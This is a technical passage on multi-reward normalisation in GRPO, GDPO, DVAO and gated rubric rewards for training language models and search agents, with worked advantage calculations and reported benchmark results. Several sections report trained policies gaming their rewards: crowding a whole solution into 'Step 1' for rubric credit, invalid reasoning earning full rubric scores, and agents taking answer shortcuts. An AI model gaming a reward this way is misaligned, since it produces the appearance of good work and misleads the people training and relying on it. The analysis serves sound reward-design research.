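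The format reward affects advantages again whenever a few rollouts fail the format check. One failure in eight gives it a spread of 0.33, two thirds of the maximum. If all eight answers are wrong, the rollout that fails the check gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven each get +0.38. If four answers are correct and the format failure is one of them, that answer's total reward is 1, the same as a properly formatted wrong answer's, so both get −0.77. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that once a recipe has added the rewards, a rollout's own scores affect its advantage only through their total.

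### Mismatch between prompts

A training recipe may use different rewards for different prompts, such as a check scored 0 or 1 for mathematics and a judge's rating from 0 to 10 for captions. GRPO divides the rewards in each group by that group's standard deviation, so mathematics rewards with a standard deviation of 0.5 and caption ratings with one of 2 both end up with a standard deviation of 1.

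Other algorithms do not do this. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO derives, predicts the reward with a second network, the value model, and subtracts the prediction from the rollout's actual reward. The difference is still in the reward's original units. Many implementations then normalise over the whole batch, which divides every prompt's differences by the same number. In a batch with equal numbers of mathematics and caption rollouts, if each prediction equals the prompt's mean reward, the shared standard deviation is about 1.46. Mathematics advantages are then about ±0.34 and caption advantages about ±1.37, so the captions have four times the influence.

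Using the mean of the whole batch as the baseline is worse. If half the batch is mathematics answers with an average reward of 0.5 and half is captions with an average rating of 6, the batch mean is 3.25. A correct mathematics answer with a reward of 1 then gets a negative advantage, while a poor caption rated 4 gets a positive one.

Group normalisation also changes how much each prompt counts. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves that, with rewards of 0 or 1, group normalisation trains the policy to increase a reweighted measure of success rather than the average success rate. For groups of eight responses, the paper's formula gives a weight of about 1.86 to a prompt that the policy solves half the time. The weight approaches 2.65 for prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves.

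Prompts scored by a judge also provide a learning signal more often than prompts scored only for correctness. If all eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, they receive the same reward and contribute nothing. A judge can give eight good captions a mix of 7s and 8s, and after normalisation their advantages are as large as those in a group with a mix of 2s and 9s.

### Simple remedies and their limits

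Recipes often convert every score to a scale from 0 to 1. In the first example, dividing the judge's score by 10 would reduce its spread from 2 to 0.2, and correctness would then have 2.5 times the judge's influence. The conversion gives every reward the same possible range, but influence depends on the spread of the actual scores, and a judge may use only part of its range. The translation runs went wrong even though both rewards gave values between 0 and 1.

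The conversion also requires a known minimum and maximum, which some rewards lack. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a voting reward between 0 and 1 with a reward for the model's confidence, whose scale depends on the model's vocabulary size. When the two were added before normalisation, the confidence reward had roughly ten times as much influence on the gradient as the voting reward.

Dividing a score by a constant has the same effect as lowering its weight. Dividing the 0-to-10 score by 4 would balance the first example, but only while the spreads stay the same. As a policy improves from four correct answers in eight to seven, the spread of correctness falls from 0.5 to 0.33. When all eight are correct, the spread is zero and the constant cancels, as any other weight would.

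Changing the weights has had limited effects in practice. Leng and colleagues found that halving the weight of every gated reward improved mathematics performance far less than removing those rewards. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering that reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. Their explanation is that staying short is much easier than answering correctly, so the model keeps earning the length reward even at a reduced weight.

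A recipe can also adjust its weights during training. For OCRia-1, Rangapur and colleagues keep a running average of each panel's spread. When a panel's average falls below 0.05, they reduce its weight by up to 70%. This limits the influence of a panel with nearly uniform scores while other panels still vary. The reduction has no effect in a group where only that panel varies, because the reduced weight cancels too.

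Clipping a reward limits how high or low it can count, which helps against outliers. This is separate from GRPO's clipping of token probabilities. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and a reward model with no fixed maximum gives 12 to one wrong answer and 2 to everything else. If this score is added to correctness at equal weight, the outlier raises the mean so much that all four correct answers get an advantage of −0.24, while the outlier gets +2.62. If the reward model's score is capped at 3, the correct answers get +0.77. The outlier also gets +0.77, because its extra point from the reward model offsets the point it loses for being wrong.

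A lower limit would reduce that remaining bonus, but clipping also removes real differences between scores beyond the limit. Clipping scores does not help with the all-correct group, where 0.7 and 0.8 are ordinary rubric scores. Clipping the advantages would not help there either, because ±1 is not extreme.

Setting a minimum standard deviation deals with that group more directly. With a minimum of 0.05, the group's advantages would shrink from ±1 to ±0.1. Rangapur and colleagues designed a normalisation method that sets such a minimum for each component and also clips the standardised scores. When they applied it to stored groups of rollouts, the chart and table terms gained influence, but they have not trained a model with it.

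Another option is to omit the division by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. The all-correct group then has advantages of ±0.005, compared with ±0.5 for a group split between correct and wrong answers, so the rubric's weight of 0.1 has its intended effect. However, omitting the division multiplies every advantage in a group by the same number, so the 0-to-10 judge keeps its fourfold influence within the group. It also brings back the scale mismatch between prompts that GRPO's separate scales had removed.

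Ichihara and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by standard deviation, in a simulated choice among 50 options. The three rewards varied randomly, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. Both methods learned slowly or not at all from the two rewards that varied less. In translation, Dr. GRPO did better than GRPO in four of five comparisons with the original models, so omitting the division can help even though it doesn't change the balance between rewards within each group.

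Other tests found serious problems with omitting the division. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, GRPO without it scored more than six points lower on mathematics than training without the gated rewards. They note that the length reward could still favour some correct answers over others. Liu and colleagues omitted the division on a tool-use task with correctness scores from −3 to 3 and format scores of 0 or 1. The trained model produced the correct format in 0% of its test responses.

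## Normalising each reward before adding them

Omitting GRPO's division by the standard deviation leaves the balance between rewards within a group unchanged. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA published in January 2026, keeps the division but applies it to each reward separately before adding the rewards together. This decoupled normalisation gives all rewards that vary within the group the same spread, so the balance depends much more on the weights.

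### How GDPO calculates an advantage

1. Within each group, GDPO subtracts each reward's mean and divides by that reward's standard deviation. A reward that is the same for every rollout becomes 0.
2. It multiplies each rollout's standardised rewards by their weights and adds them.
3. It standardises these sums over the whole batch.

For rollout i, with r_ik as its score on reward k, the calculation is

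$$A_i^{(k)} = \frac{r_{ik}-\bar r_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad S_i = \sum_k w_k A_i^{(k)}, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{S_i - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(S)+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant.

In the earlier group of eight answers, correctness was scored 0 or 1 and the judge's score was 4 or 8, so GRPO gave the judge four times the influence of correctness. Standardising each reward separately turns both into +1 or −1. At equal weight, a correct answer with a high judge score gets +2, a wrong answer with a low score gets −2, and the other answers get 0. Halving the judge's weight now gives correctness twice the judge's influence, as the weights specify, so correct answers with low scores rise to +0.5 and wrong answers with high scores fall to −0.5.

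A recipe has to weight each reward after standardising it. If it multiplies the raw judge score by 0.5 first, the standard deviation also halves, so standardising cancels the weight.

GDPO also changes the advantages when every answer is correct. With a rubric weight of 0.1, GRPO turns rubric scores of 0.7 and 0.8 into advantages of −1 and +1. GDPO turns them into −0.1 and +0.1 before the batch step, a tenth of what correctness gets in a group split evenly between right and wrong answers. If the rubric had the same weight as correctness, GDPO would also give −1 and +1 before the batch step.

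Because the sums in each group already average zero, the batch step only divides the whole batch by one number. This keeps the advantages from growing as a recipe adds rewards, and it does not change the balance between rewards. The number depends on how many groups have any variation in reward. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that, with a single reward, the batch step multiplies GRPO's advantages by √(B/M), where B is the number of groups and M is the number in which the reward varies. If only a quarter of the groups vary, their advantages double. If only the rubric reward varied anywhere in the batch, the batch step would undo its weight of 0.1 and restore the advantages to their full size.

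### The two-rollout example

Liu and colleagues motivate GDPO with a problem other than scale mismatch. They consider a group of two rollouts, each scored with two rewards that are either 0 or 1, so a rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2.

| Totals of the two rollouts | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
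| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Equal totals | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With two rollouts, GRPO's division by the sample standard deviation always turns unequal reward totals into advantages of ±0.71. GRPO therefore updates the policy equally strongly whether the better rollout scored higher on one reward or on both. GDPO, which normalises each reward before adding them, makes the update twice as strong when the rollout scored higher on both. Liu and colleagues call GRPO's loss of this distinction reward collapse, and they count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce. GDPO produces more, and the difference grows with the number of rollouts or rewards. Omitting the division by the standard deviation from GRPO also separates totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but it adds few distinct sets in larger groups.

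One illustration of GDPO wrongly gives non-zero advantages to three rollouts with rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one measure and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Each rollout's rewards total 1, so GRPO gives them all zero advantage. GDPO does the same at equal weight, because each rollout scores 1 on one measure and 0 on the other, and the standardised rewards cancel.

Counting distinct advantages is also a weak test of a method, because it can give two rollouts different advantages and still rank the worse one higher.

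### Training models to call tools

To test whether the calculation helps in practice, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters on 4,000 examples, each with a question and the correct calls to external tools. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and measured how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values matched those in the correct calls. The format reward was 1 if every required field appeared in the right order and 0 otherwise. Training lasted 100 steps, with four rollouts per question. The scores below come from the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, and those for trained models are averages over five runs.

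| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better on both measures at both sizes, though the format gain for the larger model was only 0.59 points. Five runs per method make the result more credible than most comparisons in this literature. But plain GRPO has no batch step, so the comparison tests separate normalisation and the batch step together. The batch step matters, because GDPO occasionally failed to converge without it.

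GDPO's benefit was narrower in a coding experiment that rewarded passing tests, avoiding crashes and compilation errors, and keeping correct solutions short. Pass rates under GDPO and GRPO differed by at most 0.7 points on four benchmarks, but GDPO reduced the share of programs with errors by 0.7 to 2.0 points. GDPO also did better than GRPO in most of the paper's mathematics experiments with a length reward.

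The run that didn't divide by the standard deviation learned correctness about as well as GDPO during training but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but the reward ranges suggest a more specific explanation. Within a group, correctness can vary by 6 points and format by only 1. GRPO's division gives a full-sized update to groups in which only the format varies. Without it, those updates are small compared with the ones for correctness. The untrained 1.5B model also produced the correct format in under 5% of test responses, so it had few successes to learn from. GDPO gives rare successes more weight. If one rollout in four has the right format, its standardised format score is +1.73 and the others get −0.58.

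Dividing by the standard deviation can help even with a single reward. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) analyses this division as an adaptive step size that makes larger updates on prompts where the objective is smoother. In tests on the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH, the benefit was greatest in the middle of training. Noisy gradients could hide the benefit early on, and it stopped growing late in training.

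### One formatting mistake among sixteen rollouts

Normalising each reward separately amplifies the penalty for a rare failure as well as the bonus for a rare success. Suppose eight of the 16 rollouts in a group are correct and 15 have the right format. The one with the wrong format is correct. Both rewards are 0 or 1 and have equal weight.

Correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its standardised scores are +1 and −1. Format has a mean of 0.9375 and a standard deviation of about 0.242. The misformatted rollout therefore gets a standardised format score of (0 − 0.9375)/0.242 ≈ −3.87, and each of the others gets about +0.26.

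| Rollout | Number | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 7 | +1.13 | +1.26 |
| Wrong, right format | 8 | −0.88 | −0.74 |
| Correct, wrong format | 1 | −0.88 | −2.87 |

GRPO gives the misformatted correct answer the same advantage as the wrong ones, while GDPO penalises it almost four times as heavily as a wrong one. With the sample standard deviation, the GDPO advantages would be −2.78 for the misformatted correct answer and −0.72 for a wrong one. The batch step divides all of these advantages by the same number, so it cannot change their order.

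This may be acceptable if a program cannot use a misformatted answer. It is a poor outcome if the format reward is meant to encourage tidiness, because training then makes the whole response less likely, including its correct reasoning.

In general, the only rollout to fail a pass-or-fail check in a group of G gets a standardised score of −√(G − 1). That is −2.65 with eight rollouts, −3.87 with 16 and −7.94 with 64, so the penalty gets harsher as groups get larger, even though larger groups usually make estimates more reliable. In the 16-rollout example, a format weight below about 0.48 would put the correct answer back above the wrong ones. With 64 rollouts, half of them correct and one of the correct ones misformatted, the weight would have to be below about 0.25. With a fixed weight, the penalty for a formatting mistake relative to a wrong answer therefore varies with group size.

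A noisy rubric score can have the same effect. If a judge gives 0.80 to 15 rollouts and 0.79 to the sixteenth, the sixteenth also gets a normalised rubric reward of −3.87, even though the difference may be noise. GDPO rescales such a small spread to unit standard deviation in every group, whereas under GRPO it has little influence as long as correctness varies.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO with one reward. Other things being equal, the minimum mean squared error of a prompt's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. If their standard deviation falls to a tenth, that minimum rises a hundredfold. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) measured how much standardisation stretched rewards in agents trained with GRPO on summed rewards. The software standardised rewards over all the steps of four attempts at a task, up to 200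 steps at a time. An additional reward that was small compared with the total produced advantages with absolute values between 5 and 9. GDPO's weights would at least scale down such a reward after standardisation.

### Results from other teams

Several teams have adopted separate normalisation and report improvements. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used GDPO's three steps to train diffusion language models, which can produce several tokens at once. The rewards were accuracy, scored −1 or 1, and the average number of tokens per pass through the model. On GSM8K, separate normalisation reduced the share of rollout pairs with almost identical advantages. Without it, training was noisier and slower and reached a lower peak.

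*Two is better than one* found a similar pattern when it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with two rewards, one for voting and format and one for confidence. With separate normalisation, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 73.0% and stayed near its peak. When the rewards were added first, accuracy peaked early and then gradually declined. The paper attributes the difference to the higher-variance reward dominating the sum, which separate normalisation is meant to prevent.

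BalCapRL is the closest of these studies to rubric scoring. Ye and colleagues at Apple trained models to describe images, and language models judged whether the statements in a caption were correct and useful, how much of a reference caption it covered, and how well it was written. These scores vary continuously, unlike a pass-or-fail format check. Ye and colleagues report that normalising each reward separately improved on plain GRPO, but their rewards did not include a mechanical answer check, so the result is about balancing several judged scores.

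The strongest contrary result is in *DVAO*, by Jiang, Song and colleagues at Alibaba (2026). They trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and for staying within a length limit, and tested them on five benchmarks.

| Training method | Accuracy, 4B model | Accuracy, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.78% | 33.31% |
| Add the rewards, then standardise | 38.99% | 46.26% |
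| Standardise each reward, then add | 38.75% | 45.42% |
| GDPO | 13.41% | 14.69% |
| DVAO | 42.19% | 47.49% |

Both GDPO models learned to keep their responses short at the expense of accuracy. After training, 97.8% of one model's responses and almost 100% of the other's were within the length limit, but both models were far less accurate than before.

Separate normalisation probably did not cause the collapse, because the runs that standardised each reward without GDPO's batch step did not collapse. Jiang and colleagues describe that step as GDPO's addition to separate normalisation. However, Liu and colleagues found that training was less stable without it. The step only changes the size of the updates, so the conflict may come from the learning rate or another implementation detail. The table also does not support separate normalisation itself, which did slightly worse than the ordinary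 sum for both models.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, reports four more failures. The first version, which treated five rewards equally, did not work, the second was unstable, and two later ones learned nothing. None beat a single reward that rewarded secondary qualities only when the answer was correct. The report concludes that the additional rewards diluted the correctness signal. This is plausible because, with five uncorrelated rewards of equal weight and spread, correctness has a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage. But the evidence is a summary of logs, and one of the runs also ran out of memory. The report also expands the method's name as "Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization", so the method may differ from NVIDIA's.

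### Attempts to correct the weighting

Jiang and colleagues propose Dynamic Variance-adaptive Advantage Optimization (DVAO) as a remedy for noisy rewards with small spreads. It standardises each reward separately, then multiplies its weight by its spread in the group:

$$A_i^{\text{DVAO}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k A_i^{(k)}}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k} = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sum_k w_k\sigma_k}$$

Here R_i is the ordinary weighted total. Multiplying by the spread cancels the earlier division by it, so the expression on the right has the same numerator as GRPO's advantage. Within a group, DVAO's advantages are therefore GRPO's times a constant, and the rewards are balanced exactly as in GRPO. In the 16-rollout example, the misformatted correct answer and the wrong answers tie again, at −0.59.

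DVAO differs from GRPO in dividing by the sum of the rewards' separate spreads. This sum does not shrink when rewards conflict, so DVAO avoids the amplification that conflicts cause in GRPO. Its advantages are never larger in magnitude than GRPO's, which may explain its better results in the table. DVAO does not help when every answer is correct and only the rubric score varies, because the rubric's weight still cancels.

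*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* instead multiplies GDPO's weights by factors that depend on how saturated each reward is. Without those factors, the method is the same as GDPO. Reducing the weight of a nearly mastered reward would address the formatting example, where 15 of the 16 rollouts already pass the check. Multiplying the format reward's weight by a factor below 0.48 would be enough to rank the correct answer above the wrong ones. *SAW* (2026) proposes weights that change with the stage of training. It also reports that the format reward is not always the first to saturate. On the tool-calling task, under GRPO with equal weights, correctness levelled off quickly while the format reward was still changing.

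Normalising each reward separately also doesn't remove the correlations between them. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* points out that each reward's covariance with the summed advantage still depends on the other rewards. Suppose a recipe gives equal weight to a correctness reward and two rubric scores, where the rubric scores have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and none with correctness. Each rubric score then has a covariance of 1.8 with the sum, compared with 1 for correctness. Splitting one quality into two overlapping scores therefore raises its influence, even though every score has the same spread.

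*CorrGRPO* offers a correction for correlated rewards that can replace the standard deviation in GDPO's batch step. At that step, the correction multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it changes the size of the update but not the extra influence of the overlapping scores.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects more broadly that GDPO is still a form of reward weighting, because it combines all the rewards into one advantage before updating the policy. Conflicting rewards can therefore still interfere with each other.

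### Keeping the rubric apart from the answer check

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested separate normalisation on mathematics problems with known answers, using a rubric judge, which GDPO's experiments lacked. Its method, SRaR, standardises the outcome reward and the rubric reward separately, then adds the results.

The policy has to write its solution in numbered steps. For each criterion, the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, decides whether the solution meets it and names the step it applies to. SRaR adds up the rubric credit for each step and standardises it across the rollouts for the same problem. The advantage of a token t in step k of rollout i is

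$$\hat A_i^{(t)} = \frac{r_{\text{base},i}-\mu_{\text{base}}}{\sigma_{\text{base}}} + \bar d_{k,i}, \qquad r_{\text{base},i} = 0.9\,r_{\text{acc},i} + 0.1\,r_{\text{fmt},i}$$

where d̄ is the standardised rubric credit for the step. Accuracy and format are still added before standardisation, so only the rubric is kept apart.

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode for 200 steps, with eight rollouts per problem, and then removed parts of the method. The scores are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks.

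| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training, with numbered steps | 53.02 |
| Rubrics as Rewards, one score for the whole response | 68.96 |
| SRaR with outcome and rubric merged into one reward | 72.06 |
| Full SRaR | 72.53 |
| SRaR without normalisation of step scores across rollouts | 56.76 |

Merging the two sources lowered the average by only 0.47 points. The merged version did better on three benchmarks, tied on one and did worse on two, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench. Xie and colleagues suggest that merging lets variation in the rubric disturb the baseline for correctness, but the small and uneven difference is weak evidence for that. The merged version, which still directed the reward to particular steps, kept 3.10 points of SRaR's 3.57-point lead over Rubrics as Rewards.

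The two rewards may also have agreed too often for normalising them separately to matter much. In a sample of 100 training responses, correct ones met 74.2% of the recommended-step criteria and incorrect ones met 24.7%. If two rewards rank the rollouts in nearly the same way, how they are added makes little difference.

The collapse to 56.76 has a different cause. Without normalisation across rollouts, the group's average is not subtracted, so a criterion that every response meets still raises the advantage. The policy learned to put its entire solution into "Step 1", because it could earn all the rubric credit there. The experiment therefore shows the need to subtract the average, but does not test whether the rubric reward also needs to be divided by its own standard deviation.

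A rollout can still inflate its advantage by exploiting the rubric under Xie and colleagues' formula, although they claim that normalising the rewards separately prevents this. In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, all properly formatted, a wrong answer has an outcome advantage of −1. If one of its steps has a standardised rubric score of +1.5, the tokens in that step get a total advantage of +0.5 and become more probable. This is partly intentional, since a wrong answer can contain good steps, but the same thing would happen if the judge mistakenly gave a bad step a high score. Separate normalisation does guarantee that one rollout's rubric score cannot change the outcome part of any advantage.

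In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit from standardising the rewards separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with an answer check and a rubric judge that scored the reasoning 0, 0.5 or 1. On OlympiadBench, the best accuracy was 46.3% with the answer check alone and 46.7% when they multiplied the two scores before standardising. It rose to 51.3% when they standardised the answer reward over the whole group and the rubric score among the correct answers only, then added the results.

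Both combined versions withhold rubric credit from wrong answers, so the 4.6-point difference between them reflects how they normalise. The two calculations give identical advantages when every answer is correct, but they differ when a group contains both correct and wrong answers. Suppose four of eight answers are wrong, two are correct with a rubric score of 1, and two are correct with a score of 0.5. Multiplying first gives the correct answers advantages of +1.51 and +0.30, while PAPO gives them +2 and 0. PAPO therefore puts more weight on the quality of the reasoning among correct answers. A larger rubric weight might have achieved some of the same gain without separate normalisation.

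## Paying rubric credit only on correct answers

Xie and colleagues' formula can reinforce a high-scoring step in a wrong answer. A gate prevents this by giving one reward only to responses that have earned another, usually the correctness reward. The policy then cannot make up for a wrong answer with high scores for reasoning, citations or style.

### Four gate formulas

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained search agents, which are language models that answer questions by searching the web and reading pages. Their method, C-GRPO, uses a multiplicative gate:

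$$R_i = (1-\alpha)\,R_{o,i} + \alpha\,R_{o,i}\,\hat R_{r,i}, \qquad \hat R_{r,i} = \frac{R_{r,i}}{\max_j R_{r,j}}$$

R_o is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, R_r is the share of rubric criteria that the rollout meets, and α is the rubric weight. A wrong answer earns 0 regardless of its rubric score. With α at 0.3, a correct answer earns between 0.7 and 1, so it always ranks above a wrong one, and the rubric score only affects the order among correct answers.

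Dividing by the group's best rubric score keeps that order but changes how much each criterion adds to the reward. For a correct answer, one more criterion adds 0.03 if the best rollout in the group met ten criteria, and 0.15 if it met only two. A single mistake by the judge therefore changes the reward more on questions where every rollout does badly on the rubric.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, write their rule for questions about very long documents as two cases:

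$$r = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\,r_o + \alpha\,r_{rb} & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They call this a positive-only strategy. Because the outcome reward is either 0 or 1, the formula is the same as C-GRPO's, including the division of the rubric score by the group's maximum. The rubric is simpler and needs no judge. Each training question comes with a list of the people, places and things that its chain of reasoning passes through, and the rubric score is the share of them that appear in the response.

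Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, trained models to reason about images. With their weights filled in, the reward is

$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{right}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{right}}\,R_{\text{rule}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{cons}})$$

R_fmt is the format reward and R_right is the answer check. For R_rule, a program compares each step's result with the results in a reference solution and returns the share of steps that match. R_cons is 1 if the last step's result agrees with the reported answer. The gate multiplies only the third term, so a wrong answer in the right format still earns 0.10. A correct answer in the right format earns 0.35 if none of its steps match and about 1.21 if all of them do.

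In this formula, agreement with the reference can be worth more than three times as much as the correct answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a valid solution by another route may get incomplete credit. An invalid solution can also get full credit, because the program compares results and ignores the reasoning. For example, a solution that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 in a single step by crossing out the 6s gets the full 1.21 if the reference also contains 1/4.

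Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the collection subtitled *What Broke & Why*, replaces the 0-or-1 gate with a gradual one:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\operatorname{sigmoid}(F_1)\cdot A$$

F₁ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the answer's wording overlaps with that of the stored answer. A is the sum of the auxiliary rewards. For Verma's search agent, these are credit for basing the answer on retrieved text, minus penalties for extra tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. A is multiplied by 0 when F₁ is 0, by 0.31 when F₁ is 0.5, and by 0.73 when F₁ is 1.

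| Gate | Wrong answer | Correct, no rubric credit | Correct, full rubric credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-GRPO and LongTraceRL, α = 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| StructReward, right format | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1.21 |
| Verma's soft gate | 0 if no words overlap | 1 | 1 + 0.73A |

The soft gate does not guarantee that an answer with a higher F₁ earns a higher reward. An answer with an F₁ of 0.8 and an A of 0.5 earns about 1.08, while one with an F₁ of 1 and an A of 0 earns only 1. This may be harmless if the first answer only words the right fact differently, but a mistake can produce the same F₁.

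Verma prefers the gradual gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO never differentiates the reward. It treats the advantage as a fixed number and multiplies it by the gradient of the token probabilities, so a jump in the reward formula causes no problem. The gradual gate helps because F₁ gives partial credit, which it would also do in a plain product of F₁ and A.

Giving rubric credit only to correct answers does not necessarily discourage a badly reasoned correct answer. The digit-cancelling solution has a rubric score of 0.1, so its reward is 0.73 when α is 0.3. In a group with three sound solutions and four wrong answers, its advantage is +0.56, compared with +1.13 for a sound solution. Training therefore still makes digit-cancelling more probable, but with about half the strength it applies to a sound solution. In this group, α would have to exceed about 0.63 to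 make the advantage negative. If six solutions are sound and only one answer is wrong, the group's mean reward rises to 0.84 and the digit-cancelling solution's advantage falls to −0.34 with α still at 0.3.

### Training search agents with C-GRPO

Zhang and colleagues used questions that involve a chain of lookups. One starts with a fundraising body for three health organisations, moves through a hospital, a city of stone buildings, its bus station and a highway, and asks who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s. An agent can find the answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, from the last clue or two, and checking only the answer gives it the same reward as working through the whole chain.

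Their rubric breaks each question into single-fact statements, with placeholders for the names the agent has to find. A statement counts as met if it passes three tests.

1. The final response names every hidden entity in the statement.
2. The web pages that the response cites support the statement once those names replace the placeholders.
3. A chain of other supported statements connects it to the final answer.

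The judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, applies the first two tests, and a graph search applies the third. The names do not have to match the ones used to build the question. The judge receives the content of at most 20 cited pages, so an agent cannot raise its score by citing everything it opened. Zhang and colleagues checked the judge by hand on ten trajectories and found it right on 97.7% of 128 entities and 95.1% of 164 statements.

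The experiments started from two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each model was first trained to imitate 832 successful searches by GLM-4.6, then trained with reinforcement learning for three passes over 2,234 questions. The agents produced eight rollouts per question, and α was 0.3. A rollout that broke the format or exceeded the token or tool-call limit earned 0. DeepSeek-v3.2 also decided whether the final answers were correct, so both rewards came from the same language model.

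The training limit was 64,000 tokens. The scores below are percentages of questions answered correctly when the agents could use 128,000.

| Model | Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Imitation only | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| 4B | Answer-only GRPO | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 4B | C-GRPO | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| 30B | Imitation only | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
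| 30B | Answer-only GRPO | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| 30B | C-GRPO | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

Under the longer token limit, C-GRPO outperformed answer-only training on all four benchmarks at both model sizes, by an average of 8.0 points for the smaller model and 6.0 for the larger. Under the 64,000-token limit, the average gains were 5.1 and 2.6 points. The gains were larger under the longer limit partly because the answer-only agents did poorly there. On xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA, answer-only training lowered the 4B model's scores under the longer limit, though it had raised them under the shorter one.

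Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. During answer-only training, the number of tool calls fell, rose slightly and then kept falling, whereas under C-GRPO it fell at first and then kept rising. On the scenic-road question, the answer-only agent stopped after 21 rounds with the right answer, although it had guessed that the city might be Ottawa and left the city out of its explanation. The C-GRPO agent took 41 rounds and identified the city as Kingston, Ontario.

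A comparison on BrowseComp questions that all the 30B agents could finish within 64,000 tokens shows the same pattern. The rubrics for these questions averaged 10.1 statements. The agent met 4.5 of them before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after answer-only training and 5.2 after C-GRPO. The increase after C-GRPO is expected, because C-GRPO trains on the rubric. The drop after answer-only training is more informative, because that reward neither encouraged nor discouraged citing evidence.

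The improvement also carried over to DeepResearch Bench, where tasks have no single correct answer and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades long research reports against rubrics. The 4B model scored 37.5 after C-GRPO and 34.8 after answer-only training, and the 30B model scored 42.0 and 39.3, respectively.

### Removing the gate

These comparisons show that adding a gated rubric helped, but not whether the gate was necessary. To test that, Zhang and colleagues trained the 4B agent with the rubric reward added for every rollout, correct or not. It scored 13.3, 14.0, 40.3 and 40.8 on the four benchmarks, in the table's order, compared with 17.5, 24.7, 54.0 and 50.2 with the gate. All four ungated scores were also lower than those from answer-only training.

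Their explanation is that wrong answers can earn more than the group's average reward. Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct and meets the whole rubric, three finish with wrong answers but score 0.9 on the rubric, and four run over the length limit and earn 0. At α = 0.3, each wrong answer earns 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The group's mean is (1 + 3 × 0.27)/8 ≈ 0.226, so the wrong answers get positive advantages.

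| Rollout | Number | Reward without gate | Advantage without gate | Advantage with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, full rubric score | 1 | 1 | +2.43 | +2.65 |
| Wrong, rubric score 0.9 | 3 | 0.27 | +0.14 | −0.38 |
| Over the limit | 4 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.38 |

An advantage of +0.14 is small, but the effect is much larger when no rollout is correct. If the correct rollout had also run over the limit, each wrong answer would get +1.29. The weight of 0.3 would not reduce this advantage, because the weight cancels when only the rubric score varies. With the gate, that group contributes nothing.

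Zhang and colleagues say that groups with few correct rollouts or many overlong ones are common early in training, before the agent learns to search efficiently. A policy that learns from these groups gets better at documenting wrong answers. This explanation fits the low scores, but they do not count the affected groups, and they report only one training result for each version.

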